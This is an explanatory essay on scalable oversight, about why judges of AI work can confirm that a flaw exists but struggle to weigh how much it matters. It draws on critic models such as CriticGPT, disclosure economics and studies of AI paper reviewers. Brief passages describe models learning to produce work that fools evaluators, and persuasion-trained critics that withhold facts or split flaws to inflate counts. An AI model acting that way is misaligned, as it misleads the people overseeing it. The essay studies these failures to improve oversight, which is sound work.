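# When a judge can confirm a flaw but cannot tell how much it matters

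## What can a judge confirm about a flaw, and what is left to expertise?

Developers train modern AI assistants partly on judgments of the assistants' own work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what rated highly. After training, people also have to judge a model's work when they decide whether to run its program, publish its proof or rely on its analysis of an experiment. Both kinds of judgment require people who can tell good work from bad. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, pointed out that fully checking a piece of code or a claim about the world takes a lot of effort and expertise. Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, wrote that language models had already passed the point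 at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output without help. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem scalable oversight.

One way around this is to have a second AI system look for faults. The author is the person or AI system whose work is being judged, and may defend it. The critic points out flaws in the work. The judge knows less than either of them and must accept, reject or score the work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also counts a trusted model as a judge, such as one that predicts what a human would decide.

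Critics help judges notice flaws. When Saunders and colleagues gave people model-written critiques of summaries, those people found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model, caught more deliberately planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, but they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library.

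In training, a judge's mistake can affect the model's later answers. Saunders and colleagues warned that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model might learn to give solutions that look good to them but have systematic flaws. Letting a serious flaw pass rewards the model for it, while punishing a trivial one pushes the model to avoid it, perhaps by neglecting something that matters more.

The case for critics rests on the assumption, which Saunders and colleagues state openly, that judging a criticism should be simpler than judging the work. Their example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding it. The assumption is plainly right for some tasks, such as one of their test problems, a logic puzzle in which a model has to assign true or false to letters so that every clause in a long formula is true. Finding a suitable assignment can be hard, but a critic can show that a proposed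 assignment fails by naming one false clause, which a judge can check in seconds. The clause is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a judge check a claim without the expertise needed to find it.

The puzzle's rules require every clause to be true, so one false clause is a decisive flaw, meaning one that is enough by itself to reject the work. Once the judge has confirmed the flaw's existence (whether the fact the critic points to is true of the work), the judge doesn't need to assess its significance, or severity (how much a true flaw should change the verdict, given what the work is for). Few programs, proofs or experiments can be judged this way.

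### The fact, the link and the verdict

A criticism of ordinary work usually makes three claims, though the critic may state only one. The first is a fact about the work. The second is a link between that fact and what the work concludes or the job it has to do. The third is a verdict that the judge should therefore reject the work, ask for a repair, or accept it anyway. Only the first claim concerns the flaw's existence, and the other two concern its significance.

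The standard vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which is about how people actually defend what they assert. Toulmin distinguished a claim from the data offered to support it, and both from the warrant, a general rule that permits the step from data to claim. In one of his examples, a prosecutor claims that a man named Wilkinson has broken the traffic laws. The data are that two policemen timed him at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area. The warrant is that anyone who drives faster than 30 in such an area commits an offence.

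A challenger can ask the prosecutor for data ("What have you got to go on?") or for a warrant ("How do you get there?"). Toulmin argued that more data cannot answer the second question, because the same question can be asked about the new data. Two more policemen with stopwatches would make Wilkinson's speed more certain but would not help establish the speed limit. Toulmin compared this distinction to the one courts draw between questions of fact and questions of law. In a criticism, the fact supplies the data, the link needs a warrant, and the verdict is the claim that the critic wants the judge to accept. Rechecking the fact can make the judge more certain of the data but cannot supply the warrant.

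A judge who has a sound warrant may still not know whether it applies to the case at hand. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the rest of Toulmin's scheme, including the backing that shows why a warrant holds and the rebuttals, or exceptional circumstances, that set it aside. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda and is therefore presumably a British subject, unless, say, his parents were aliens or he has since become an American. A judge needs to know enough about nationality law to ask about these exceptions, because closer study of the evidence that Harry was born in Bermuda won't reveal them. Toulmin also held that the standards for assessing arguments differ between fields, since a rule about whales rests on biological classification and a rule about Bermudans on statutes. If he was right, skill at weighing flaws in one subject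 may not transfer to another.

### A file-access function

A short program shows the limit of a judge's competence. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked programmers in a study to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside a folder called "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues later used a GPT-4 answer to the same task to illustrate what CriticGPT does. GPT-4's function converts the path to its full form and opens the file if the resulting text starts with "/safedir".

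CriticGPT commented that this test is insecure because users could get around it with symbolic links (folder entries that redirect to a file elsewhere) or similarly named folders. It recommended a function that compares paths folder by folder.

For the similarly named directories, suppose the machine also has a folder called "/safedir_old" containing a file "keys.txt". The path "/safedir_old/keys.txt" starts with "/safedir", so it passes the test, and the function opens a file outside the permitted folder. The path is a certificate that the flaw exists, and anybody who can compare two strings of letters can confirm it without knowing any Python.

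For the link, the judge needs a general rule, roughly that a test which compares paths character by character does not reliably keep users inside a folder. A non-expert can find some support for this rule in the literature. Python's maintainers warn, in documentation that Chromium keeps a copy of, that another function that works one character at a time is not secure for finding the common part of two paths, and they have deprecated it. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()*, reports that this function has caused security problems even in programs whose developers were explicitly trying to prevent them. This is decent evidence that tests of this kind can let users out of the folder, so the critic's fact is at least relevant.

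How much the flaw matters depends on facts that are not in the code. If nothing outside "/safedir" has a name beginning with the same letters, there is nothing to reach, at least until somebody creates, say, a backup folder with such a name. If only the machine's owner enters paths, the flaw gives no new access, because the owner can already open the neighbouring files. If the program runs under an account that the operating system bars from the other folder, the file stays closed even if the function's own check fails. A judge could request some of this information, but would have to know what to ask and recognize when an answer is good enough, which is a large part of what a security expert contributes.

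CriticGPT also objected that the function opens files only for reading, and that it prints details of any error, which might reveal sensitive information. A judge can confirm both behaviours as easily as the fact about folder names, but checking the facts alone leaves three confirmed complaints and no way to rank them. McAleese and colleagues present the review as a case in which the critic caught a real vulnerability and overstated the severity of the other issues. Opening files only for reading is, if anything, an advantage, because someone who gets past the folder check can read the neighbouring files but cannot use this function to alter them.

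The judge also could not look the answer up in the experts' marking scheme. Perry and colleagues graded solutions to this task as insecure if they stopped neither symbolic links nor paths containing ".." (which means "go up one folder"), and as partially secure if they stopped only one of the two. GPT-4's function would be graded partially secure. According to the documentation for Python's *os.path* module, normalizing a path removes the ".." steps, but removing symbolic links takes a different function, which GPT-4 did not use. The definitions of these two grades don't cover similarly named folders. A program that handled links and ".." correctly but kept the loose test on names would not count as secure, because it would make a security mistake, but it would not fit either of the lower grades. The two people who graded this task agreed closely (a kappa score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect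 agreement), but they were applying a ranking of mistakes that the researchers had already settled. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis involves some subjectivity and requires domain expertise.

The flaw turned up in 2025 in the Filesystem server of the Model Context Protocol, software through which an AI assistant such as Anthropic's Claude can read and edit files in folders that the user has approved. The security blog Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* post gives the example of a user who approves "/mnt/finance/data" and thereby also exposes the neighbouring "/mnt/finance/data-archived". How bad that is depends on what the archive holds and whether the user minded sharing it. The vulnerability database entry in NIST's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025) carries a score of 7.3 out of 10, or "High", which GitHub supplied, and no score from NIST, the US standards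 agency that runs the database. A record at GCVE (2025) adds a triage note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no exploitation, no prospect of automating an attack, and only partial technical impact. The two assessments are compatible because GitHub scored how severe the weakness could be, while CISA was sorting vulnerabilities by how urgently people need to act on them.

### Why the same flaw can be decisive or trivial

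How much a flaw matters always depends on the purpose, even when the flaw itself is the same. Read strictly, the task that Perry and colleagues set forbids any access outside "/safedir", so the loose test on names is decisive if the question is whether GPT-4's function meets its specification. It is also decisive for a company that wants to let strangers fetch files from a server where the next folder holds customer records. It hardly matters for a student learning how to open a file. A colleague reviewing a first draft would ask for a repair, which here means changing a line or so.

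During training, the contractor who scores GPT-4's answer has no server to inspect or user to question. The score has to reflect some idea of how people will typically use such a function, and a judge without experience in the field has little to base that idea on.

The same division between what a judge can see and what an expert must supply also appears outside file systems. With a security weakness, a judge can run the program on a bad input and watch it misbehave. But only someone who knows how attacks work and how the program is set up can assess its exploitability, meaning whether an attacker could use the weakness to cause harm under real conditions of use.

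A judge can often see that one line of a proof does not follow from the lines before it. The gap may be one that any specialist could fill in a minute, or it may be fatal, meaning that nobody can repair it without a new idea or a weaker theorem.

A confound is a factor other than the one under study that could explain an experiment's result. For example, the patients who received a drug might have been four years younger on average than those who did not. A judge can confirm the age difference, but deciding whether it could explain the difference in recovery requires knowledge of the disease.

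Research on critics has not always separated whether a flaw exists from how much it matters. Saunders and colleagues asked people for a single yes or no on whether each critique was valid and helpful. This lost little information for many of their summaries. For example, one question asked for the setting of a story about a Minecraft king, the answer said a medieval kingdom, and the critique said the answer should mention a video game. Anyone who accepts that the story is set in a video game can see why the omission matters. Recchia and colleagues built their collection of flawed solutions around errors bad enough to produce a wrong final conclusion. The collection suits a test of whether critics can find errors, but it is of little use for testing whether judges can tell how much those errors matter.

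McAleese and colleagues separated whether a flaw is real from whether it matters. They asked raters whether a critique contained a "fake problem", meaning one that isn't real, and whether it contained a "nitpick", which may be true but insignificant. They also asked whether the critique had caught a particular bug described on the rating form. Raters agreed much more about the described bug than about nitpicks or whether the critique had missed anything severe. The researchers suggest this is probably because the question about the bug is more objective. The comparison somewhat overstates how well judges can confirm facts, because the raters only had to match a comment to a bug already described to them, while a judge who meets a new complaint has no such description.

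## Why does a confirmed flaw say so little about the work as a whole?

When a judge confirms a critic's complaint, how far this should lower the judge's opinion of the work depends on how often the judge would confirm a similar complaint about good work. Someone who finds a spelling mistake in a 400-page book learns almost nothing about the book, because nearly every book that long contains one.

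Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the work is bad than if it is good. (Here "bad" just means that the judge ought not to accept the work.) Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is simplest when written with odds:

odds that the work is bad, after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

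If 30% of works are bad, the odds that a work is bad are 3 to 7 before any evidence. A flaw that is six times as likely in a bad work as in a good one (a likelihood ratio of 6) raises those odds to 18 to 7, while a flaw that is equally likely in both (a likelihood ratio of 1) leaves them unchanged. In *Good News and Bad News*, an article on the economics of information, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the quality of the thing being judged. A confirmed flaw can be close to neutral, because good works may contain it almost as often as bad ones.

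### A weak critic and a strong critic

The table uses invented figures. In every row, 30% of works are bad before the judge learns anything.

| What the judge confirms | How often in bad works | How often in good works | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the work is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true flaw, found by a weak critic | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| A true flaw, found by a strong critic | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
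| A serious flaw, which the judge can recognize as serious | 70% | 10% | 7 | 75% |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 works are bad. The weak critic finds a true flaw in 180 of the bad works and 70 of the good ones, so 180 of the 250 works with a confirmed flaw (72%) are bad. The strong critic finds a true flaw in 285 bad works and 630 good ones, so only 285 of the 915 works with a confirmed flaw (31%) are bad, barely more than the 30% among all works.

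A judge who rejects every work with a confirmed flaw does reasonably well with the weak critic, making 190 mistakes in 1,000 (120 bad works accepted and 70 good ones rejected). With the strong critic, the same rule produces 645 mistakes, nearly all of them rejections of good work. Accepting everything would produce only 300. When the strong critic reports no flaw, the probability that the work is bad falls to about 18%, but this happens for only 85 of the 1,000 works.

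The weak critic's finding is more informative because the weak critic misses most of what is wrong with good work. It notices only conspicuous flaws, which in this example are mostly in bad works, so a flaw it finds is some evidence that the work is bad. The strong critic can find those flaws too, but it also finds many minor ones, and a judge who can only confirm that each flaw is real can't tell which are serious. A judge who could tell, and rejected only the works with serious flaws, would make 160 mistakes. So as critics improve, the judge learns less from whether a flaw exists and more from how much it matters.

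Searching harder is enough to make a confirmed flaw weak evidence about the whole work. Suppose every work has 200 places where something could go wrong, such as the lines of a program, and each place independently has a 4% chance of containing a flaw in a bad work and a 2% chance in a good one. A critic that examines ten places will find at least one flaw in about 34% of bad works and 18% of good ones, so confirming a flaw raises the probability that the work is bad from 30% to 44%. A critic that examines all 200 places will find at least one flaw in practically every bad work and in 98% of good ones, so confirming a flaw leaves the probability at about 30%. Bad works have twice as many flaws on average, but confirming one flaw doesn't show the judge how many there are.

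Conference reviews give some idea of how common true flaws are in good work. For *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), Jin collected the official reviews of 48 AI safety papers from three machine-learning conferences, which had accepted half of the papers. Human reviewers had raised 670 separate concerns, about 14 per paper. Jin classed 79 of these as decisive, based on the reasons given by the area chairs (the senior reviewers responsible for the decisions). Nearly nine in ten concerns were therefore not decisive, including every concern about an accepted paper.

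These figures probably exaggerate how often good papers attract criticism, because Jin chose papers with at least two technical concerns, and some of those concerns may have been mistaken. But the general picture will be familiar to anybody who has published a paper. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) even tell an AI grader of mathematical proofs that asking whether a defect exists "carries no information".

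The argument does not apply to flaws that good work never contains. A false clause in the earlier logic puzzle, for example, shows that the work is not good, however hard the critic searched for it.

### When the critic chooses what to report

So far the critic has passed on whatever it found. A critic that wants the judge to reject the work, perhaps because its training rewarded it for persuading judges, can also choose which true flaws to report. Economists have studied this kind of selection for decades, usually with a seller in the critic's place. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. The customer could check every figure on the chart and still wonder what the salesman left off it.

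A customer who knows that a salesman is choosing which facts to reveal may still lose nothing by it. In the 1981 article, Milgrom modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission when the buyer purchases more. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them, because either the buyer can confirm them in a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proved that if both sides act sensibly and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman will reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

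Suppose a salesman's product has an official grade from one to ten. If it earned a ten, he will show the certificate. The buyer can then take silence to mean a nine at best, so a salesman with a nine will show his certificate too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade until silence means a one. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom's proof is more general and nearly as short. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full facts would. But a buyer who makes proper allowance for the salesman's motives is right on average. An estimate that is right on average and never too low can't be too high either. The buyer achieves this through extreme scepticism, assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable to the product.

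A judge could treat a critic the same way. The critic wants the work rejected, so the judge would assume that anything the critic leaves out would have helped the work. This should work even if the judge has time for only a few complaints. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then infers that the remaining facts are no better than the least favourable fact reported. By the same logic, if the worst thing an excellent critic can find in a program is that it opens files only for reading, the program is probably fine.

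That inference needs a judge who knows that opening files only for reading is a trivial complaint. Milgrom assumes the buyer has this kind of knowledge. The buyer knows how probable each fact would be for a product of each quality, and so can rank the facts and work out how much to buy once they are known. A judge who can confirm a flaw but doesn't know what it implies lacks this knowledge. Whoever wrote the file-access function could disclose everything about it, and the judge would still not know whether to accept it. Scepticism doesn't help either, because a judge who can't rank facts doesn't know which omissions to be suspicious of, and assuming the worst about everything means rejecting everything.

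Scepticism also depends on knowing that the speaker has something to withhold. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves aside the case where the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers the related problem of a listener who is unsure what a witness knows, and finds that unravelling no longer occurs. A judge is often in this position with an AI critic. If the critic doesn't mention a security hole, it may have looked and found none, or been unable to recognize one.

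Hearing from a second interested party, such as an author who answers the critic, may not tell a judge how much a flaw matters. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need the competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed one, competition is not generally enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A critic and an author may meet that condition, but the finding only concerns whether the information comes out, and a judge who hears every relevant fact from both sides may still not know which of them matter.

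### Checking only one thing

Judges are often short of time as well as expertise. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who must accept or refuse a speaker's request. Whether the request is justified depends on two aspects. The speaker knows both and wants the request accepted regardless, while the listener can check at most one. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that make the listener's decision right as often as possible, where a rule covers which aspect to check and how to respond.

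A made-up example shows why the choice of rule matters. A work has two parts, each with a badness score drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The judge should reject the work if the scores add up to at least 1, which is true of half of all works. The critic knows both scores and always asks for rejection.

If the judge always checks the first part and rejects when its score is at least 1/2, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. If the critic picks the part to check and the threshold stays at 1/2, a quarter are still wrong, but now all the mistakes are rejections of good works. Raising the threshold to 2/3 reduces the share of wrong decisions to a sixth, the lowest possible with a single threshold here. So a biased critic's knowledge can still help the judge, provided the judge requires a worse flaw when the critic chooses which part to check.

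The higher threshold works only because the judge can read the score. A judge who can confirm only that the chosen part has some flaw (a score above 0) would do so for practically every work, and rejecting works on that basis would be wrong half the time, which is no better than chance.

A critic who is allowed to show only one flaw may not choose the worst. *Selected Facts* analyses a speaker who selects what to reveal in support of a proposal, and finds that in the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, the speaker sometimes holds back the strongest fact. The listener therefore has to allow for the possibility that the case is understated. This makes a mild complaint weaker evidence that a work is good than it would be in Milgrom's model.

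### Counting the flaws

One could reply that the judge should count confirmed flaws. Almost every work has at least one, but bad works may have more, and the judge can count them without knowing how much each one matters.

Counting the flaws sometimes works very well. In the earlier example with 200 places to check, the thorough critic will find about eight flaws in a typical bad work and four in a typical good one. A count of eight has a likelihood ratio of about 4.9, which raises the probability that the work is bad from 30% to 68%. A count of four lowers it from 30% to 11%. The count recovers information that the judge lost by asking only whether there was a flaw, and the judge doesn't have to assess how severe any of the flaws are.

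The judge's task is made easier in this example, though, because all the works are the same size, the critic searches them equally thoroughly, and the judge knows roughly how many flaws to expect in good and bad work. These conditions roughly hold when one teacher marks thirty translations of the same passage, or when a company runs the same automated checker over many similar programs and records which ones later fail.

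If any of these features is missing, a count can mislead badly. Suppose the work with eight flaws had 400 places to check and the critic examined them all. We would expect eight flaws in a good work of that size and sixteen in a bad one, so the probability that this work is bad falls to about 3%. A judge who does not know how much the critic examined cannot tell whether eight flaws are a reason to reject the work or to accept it.

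With AI critics, the count also depends heavily on the model used. One of the AI reviewers that Jin tested made an average of 10.6 separate criticisms per paper when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, and 5.2 when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same prompts. A judge who compared the counts for two papers, each reviewed by a different version, would mostly be comparing the models. Using only one model does not necessarily solve the problem, because the Claude version made about eleven criticisms per paper, with little difference between accepted and rejected conference papers. Not all of these criticisms were confirmed flaws, so the test is imperfect, but it gives little reason to think that a raw count from this reviewer would help a judge much.

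Judging a work by its number of flaws also means assuming that bad work is bad throughout. This is plausible for carelessness, which tends to cause many flaws, but a proof or an experiment can be excellent apart from a single decisive flaw. Suppose that the number of trivial flaws in any work follows a Poisson distribution (the pattern for independent rare events) with an average of ten, and that bad works also have one decisive flaw. The likelihood ratio for bad over good work is then the total number of flaws divided by ten. Eleven flaws give a ratio of 1.1, and even fifteen, a high count for either kind of work, give only 1.5. If a better critic finds an average of a hundred trivial flaws instead of ten, the ratio is the count divided by a hundred, and the decisive flaw is even harder to detect from the total.

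It also isn't always clear what counts as one flaw. If a test on folder names is too loose and three different paths get past it, a critic can describe this as one problem or as three. Jin had to split the reviews into single issues and merge the duplicates before counting anything. A critic that expects the judge to count flaws has a reason to present one flaw as several.

Using the proportion of serious criticisms instead of the total number creates a different weakness, because a long list of minor points lowers the proportion without making the critic any better at judging what matters. Jin calls this "concern dilution". Another of Jin's AI reviewers, a system of several cooperating agents, treated 10% of its criticisms of accepted papers as decisive, but the share was 28% among the three most severe criticisms of each paper.

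## How well do AI critics rate the flaws they find?

A judge who cannot tell how much a flaw matters could ask the critic. Many AI critics rate flaws without being asked, by labelling them "critical" or "minor" or by claiming that they invalidate a result. These ratings are useful only if the critic has good severity calibration, meaning that the flaws it describes as serious turn out to be serious. A critic can be excellent at finding flaws but poor at rating them, so a study has to score the two abilities separately.

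### Critics of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues gave people model-written critiques of summaries and asked them to grade every flaw they reported, from minor to critical. In the project's main data collection, the scale had four levels, each meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. People with AI help found more flaws at every level, but the largest increase was in minor ones. They also criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

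The lower ratings could mean that the critic made people more accurate, or only harsher. Saunders and colleagues checked whether the critiques were valid. For summaries that people had written to be misleading, the writers accepted 71% of the critiques from people with help and 73% from people without, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest. But this check did not cover severity, so it cannot show whether a valid complaint about a missing detail justified lowering a summary's rating by most of a point. The critic did not rate severity either. It gave only a single score for how likely a critique was to be valid and helpful.

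In their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues imagined two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes no mistakes but offers only two quibbles. A single score would hide this difference, so their raters answered separate questions about the known bug described on the form, missed severe problems, and nitpicks or invented bugs. They also rated the critique's overall quality.

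The ratings showed that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the known bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques of an answer and picks the one with the highest score, which is the predicted human rating plus a bonus for each passage the critique comments on. A larger bonus produces longer critiques that miss fewer bugs but include more nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would be best for training. It presumably depends on the judge, since someone who can't recognize a nitpick may mark down a good program because of it, rather than just losing a few seconds.

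The contractors had some ability to recognize nitpicks. When they edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments, and the edited critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the originals. The edited critiques were also more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone. But other contractors from the same pool decided what counted as a nitpick, so the comparison shows that people with similar training share a sense of what is trivial, not necessarily that they are right.

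Researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second reviewer gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

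The comparison shows that the critic found important problems that people had missed, although 24% against 6% somewhat overstates its advantage. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the replication had no critic to pick out suspicious ones. In about three-quarters of the flagged cases, the critic's complaint did not lead to a substantial downgrade, either because the problem wasn't real or because it didn't matter much. McAleese and colleagues do not say how many complaints fell into each group, and the person reading the critique had to decide what counted as substantial.

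In one experiment with known right answers, the researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, where one solution passed the official tests and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the one that passed, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic failed to spot the bugs, so the result is weak evidence about severity. The task also didn't require anyone to judge severity, because a bug that makes a solution fail is decisive under the contest's rules.

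### How often AI reviewers call a flaw decisive

Jin's study of 48 AI safety papers tested severity much more directly. It covered four publicly available AI reviewers: a single-prompt reviewer; the AI Scientist project's reviewer, which revises its own review over several rounds; OpenAIReview, which works through a paper in stages; and MARG, the team of cooperating agents mentioned earlier for its long lists of minor points. Jin ran the first three on Claude Opus and all but OpenAIReview on GPT-4o. Each of the six combinations reviewed every paper three times between February and April 2026.

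To compare AI and human reviews, Jin used language models to break both into separate concerns. Each concern from a human review received a severity (fatal, major, moderate or minor) and a label for how the area chair treated it after the authors replied, such as "decisive blocker", "resolved" or "accepted limitation". Each concern from an AI review received a severity and a yes-or-no label for whether the reviewer treated it as decisive.

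A model then looked for pairs of concerns about the same problem. A pair was an exact match if fixing one concern would fix the other, and a partial match if the two shared an underlying issue but differed in scope. Concerns that were only on a similar topic did not count. GPT-5.4 Pro rechecked 191 of the candidate pairs, and people settled the cases where it disagreed with the original labels.

The table gives the main results. The false decisive rate is the share of an AI reviewer's concerns about accepted papers that it treated as decisive. Jin did not count a concern as false if it correctly pointed to a problem whose promised fix was missing from the paper. The last column gives the share of the AI reviewer's decisive concerns about rejected papers that matched a concern the area chair also treated as decisive.

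| AI reviewer | Model | Official concerns found (rejected papers) | Decisive concerns found (rejected papers) | False decisive rate (accepted papers) | "Decisive" labels that matched the area chair's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Claude Opus | 44% | 68% | 49% | 33% |
| AI Scientist | Claude Opus | 44% | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| OpenAIReview | Claude Opus | 17% | 22% | 37% | 17% |
| Single prompt | GPT-4o | 25% | 26% | 25% | 32% |
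| AI Scientist | GPT-4o | 22% | 37% | 55% | 36% |
| MARG | GPT-4o | 27% | 31% | 10% | 18% |

The single-prompt reviewer on Claude Opus was the best at finding the concerns that led to a paper's rejection, but it was much worse at recognizing when a paper had none. It called 52% of its concerns about rejected papers decisive, and 49% of its concerns about accepted ones, so the label was almost no evidence that a paper had been rejected.

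A critic that rates the problems in good and bad work as equally serious is worse than one that exaggerates everything by the same amount. A judge can learn to discount uniform exaggeration, because the critic will still give bad work the more serious ratings. If the ratings are the same for both, discounting them won't help the judge tell good work from bad.

Asking this reviewer for only its few worst complaints would not help either. Jin found that the single-prompt and AI Scientist reviewers on Claude Opus labeled at least 90% of the three most severe concerns per accepted paper as decisive. MARG used the label more selectively, and about twice as often for its concerns about rejected papers as for those about accepted ones. But it missed more than two-thirds of the official decisive concerns, and most of the concerns it labeled decisive on rejected papers were not among the official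 ones.

The AI reviewers also tended to rate problems as serious when the authors had already dealt with them. Jin looked at concerns that the area chair considered resolved, where the fix was visible in the paper that the AI reviewer read. When the single-prompt reviewer on Claude Opus raised one of these concerns, it rated the problem fatal or major 63% of the time. The figure was 34% for MARG and at least 60% for every other combination of reviewer and model.

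The human review of one accepted paper noted that its main measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate concern that the area chair regarded as resolved. The single-prompt AI reviewer wrote that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure", and treated this as fatal. Jin counts the two as the same concern with different weights, but the second also makes a stronger factual claim. An estimator can work even if the paper never formally validates it. A judge who took the lack of formal validation as confirming the AI reviewer's complaint would have confirmed only the human reviewer's.

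On another paper, the AI Scientist reviewer found 64% of the official concerns, but it overstated a minor presentation issue and understated a major methodological one.

### How far to trust these figures

Jin's study uses the area chair's decision as ground truth, so by definition no concern about an accepted paper counts as decisive. But area chairs make mistakes. Depending on the reviewer, between 42% and 83% of the AI concerns about accepted papers matched nothing in the human reviews, and an audit of 200 unmatched concerns suggested that many such concerns are legitimate. Some of the concerns that the study counts as wrongly labeled decisive may therefore be real and serious flaws that people missed.

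Flaws that the humans overlooked are unlikely to explain most of the false decisive ratings. The single-prompt reviewer on Claude Opus called roughly five of its ten or eleven concerns decisive in a typical accepted paper, while area chairs treated only about three concerns as decisive in a typical rejected one. Even if the humans had overlooked one fatal flaw in every accepted paper and the AI reviewer had caught every one, its false decisive rate would still be about 40%.

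A more worrying limitation is that most of the AI reviewers did not state severities in a form Jin could use directly. MARG labels its concerns as critical, major or minor, and the AI Scientist reviewer gives scores and an explicit decision. For OpenAIReview and the single-prompt reviewer, a model had to infer how serious each concern was meant to be from the review's structure and the strength of its language. The single-prompt reviewer writes a "reasons for rejection" section for every paper, and a concern listed there could easily look decisive. This format may explain part of the 49% false decisive rate, but not all of it, since the same prompt on GPT-4o had a rate of 25%.

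The sample is also small, with only 24 accepted papers. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 61% for the single-prompt reviewer on Claude Opus and 0% to 23% for MARG. The difference between those two is probably real, but the order of the reviewers between them is much less certain.

The AI reviewers read the final versions of accepted papers, which the authors had been able to improve, but the original versions of rejected ones. This should have made "decisive" labels rarer on accepted papers, which makes the single-prompt reviewer's nearly equal rates for the two groups harder to excuse.

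### Putting the worst flaw first

A larger study seems to point the other way. In *PRISM*, Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026) compared human reviews with those of five AI reviewers on 600 papers from the same three conferences that Jin used. They concluded that the AI reviewers were about as good as people at putting critical flaws ahead of minor ones, with scores between 0.967 and 0.984 out of 1, compared with 0.975 for human reviews.

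To calculate the score, a language model first extracts the flaws from the human and AI reviews of a paper. Another step checks them against the paper, throws out the invalid ones, and sorts the rest into "critical" (such as errors of method) and "minor" (such as typos). A critical flaw has a weight of 2 and a minor flaw a weight of 1. Each weight then shrinks according to how late the flaw appears in the review:

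score = sum of [weight ÷ log₂(position + 1)] ÷ the same sum for the best possible order

Search engines use similar formulas, because people pay most attention to the first few results. The trouble is that the score stays high even when the order is bad. Suppose a review contains one critical flaw and four minor ones. The sums for the best and worst orders are:

critical flaw first: 2 + 0.6309 + 0.5 + 0.4307 + 0.3869 = 3.9485

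critical flaw last: 1 + 0.6309 + 0.5 + 0.4307 + 0.7737 = 3.3353

Dividing the second by the first gives 0.84, the score for a review that lists its only critical flaw after four trivial ones. Listing the five flaws in random order scores 0.90 on average. If every review had this mix of flaws, the average would be 0.97 with 70% of reviews in perfect order and 30% in random order. That is better than chance, but less impressive than 0.97 sounds.

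The formula also gives a perfect score to any review whose valid flaws are all of one kind, since no order is then better than another. For example, a reviewer that misses every critical flaw and lists only five typos scores 1. This may have raised some of the averages. SEA-E, the AI reviewer that found the smallest share of critical flaws (20%), scored highest on ordering. Reviewer2 found the largest share (64%, compared with 31% for human reviews) and scored slightly below the human reviews on ordering.

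Even a perfect ordering of flaws would not answer Jin's question. A reviewer gets a higher ordering score for mentioning a flawed method before a typo, but a judge usually needs to know whether the flawed method is bad enough to reject the paper, and the order doesn't show that. A reviewer that listed its concerns perfectly from worst to least bad, but called the top half decisive on every paper, could do well in the ordering study and terribly in Jin's.

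The labels behind the score are also questionable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite checked and sorted the flaws, and Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues had 15 senior researchers redo some of its work on 25 papers. The model and the researchers agreed 78% of the time on whether a flaw was valid. On severity, their kappa score was only 0.33, where 0 means no better agreement than chance. There were only two severity categories, so the ratings could not differ by more than one step, though Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues cite the lack of larger differences as reassuring.

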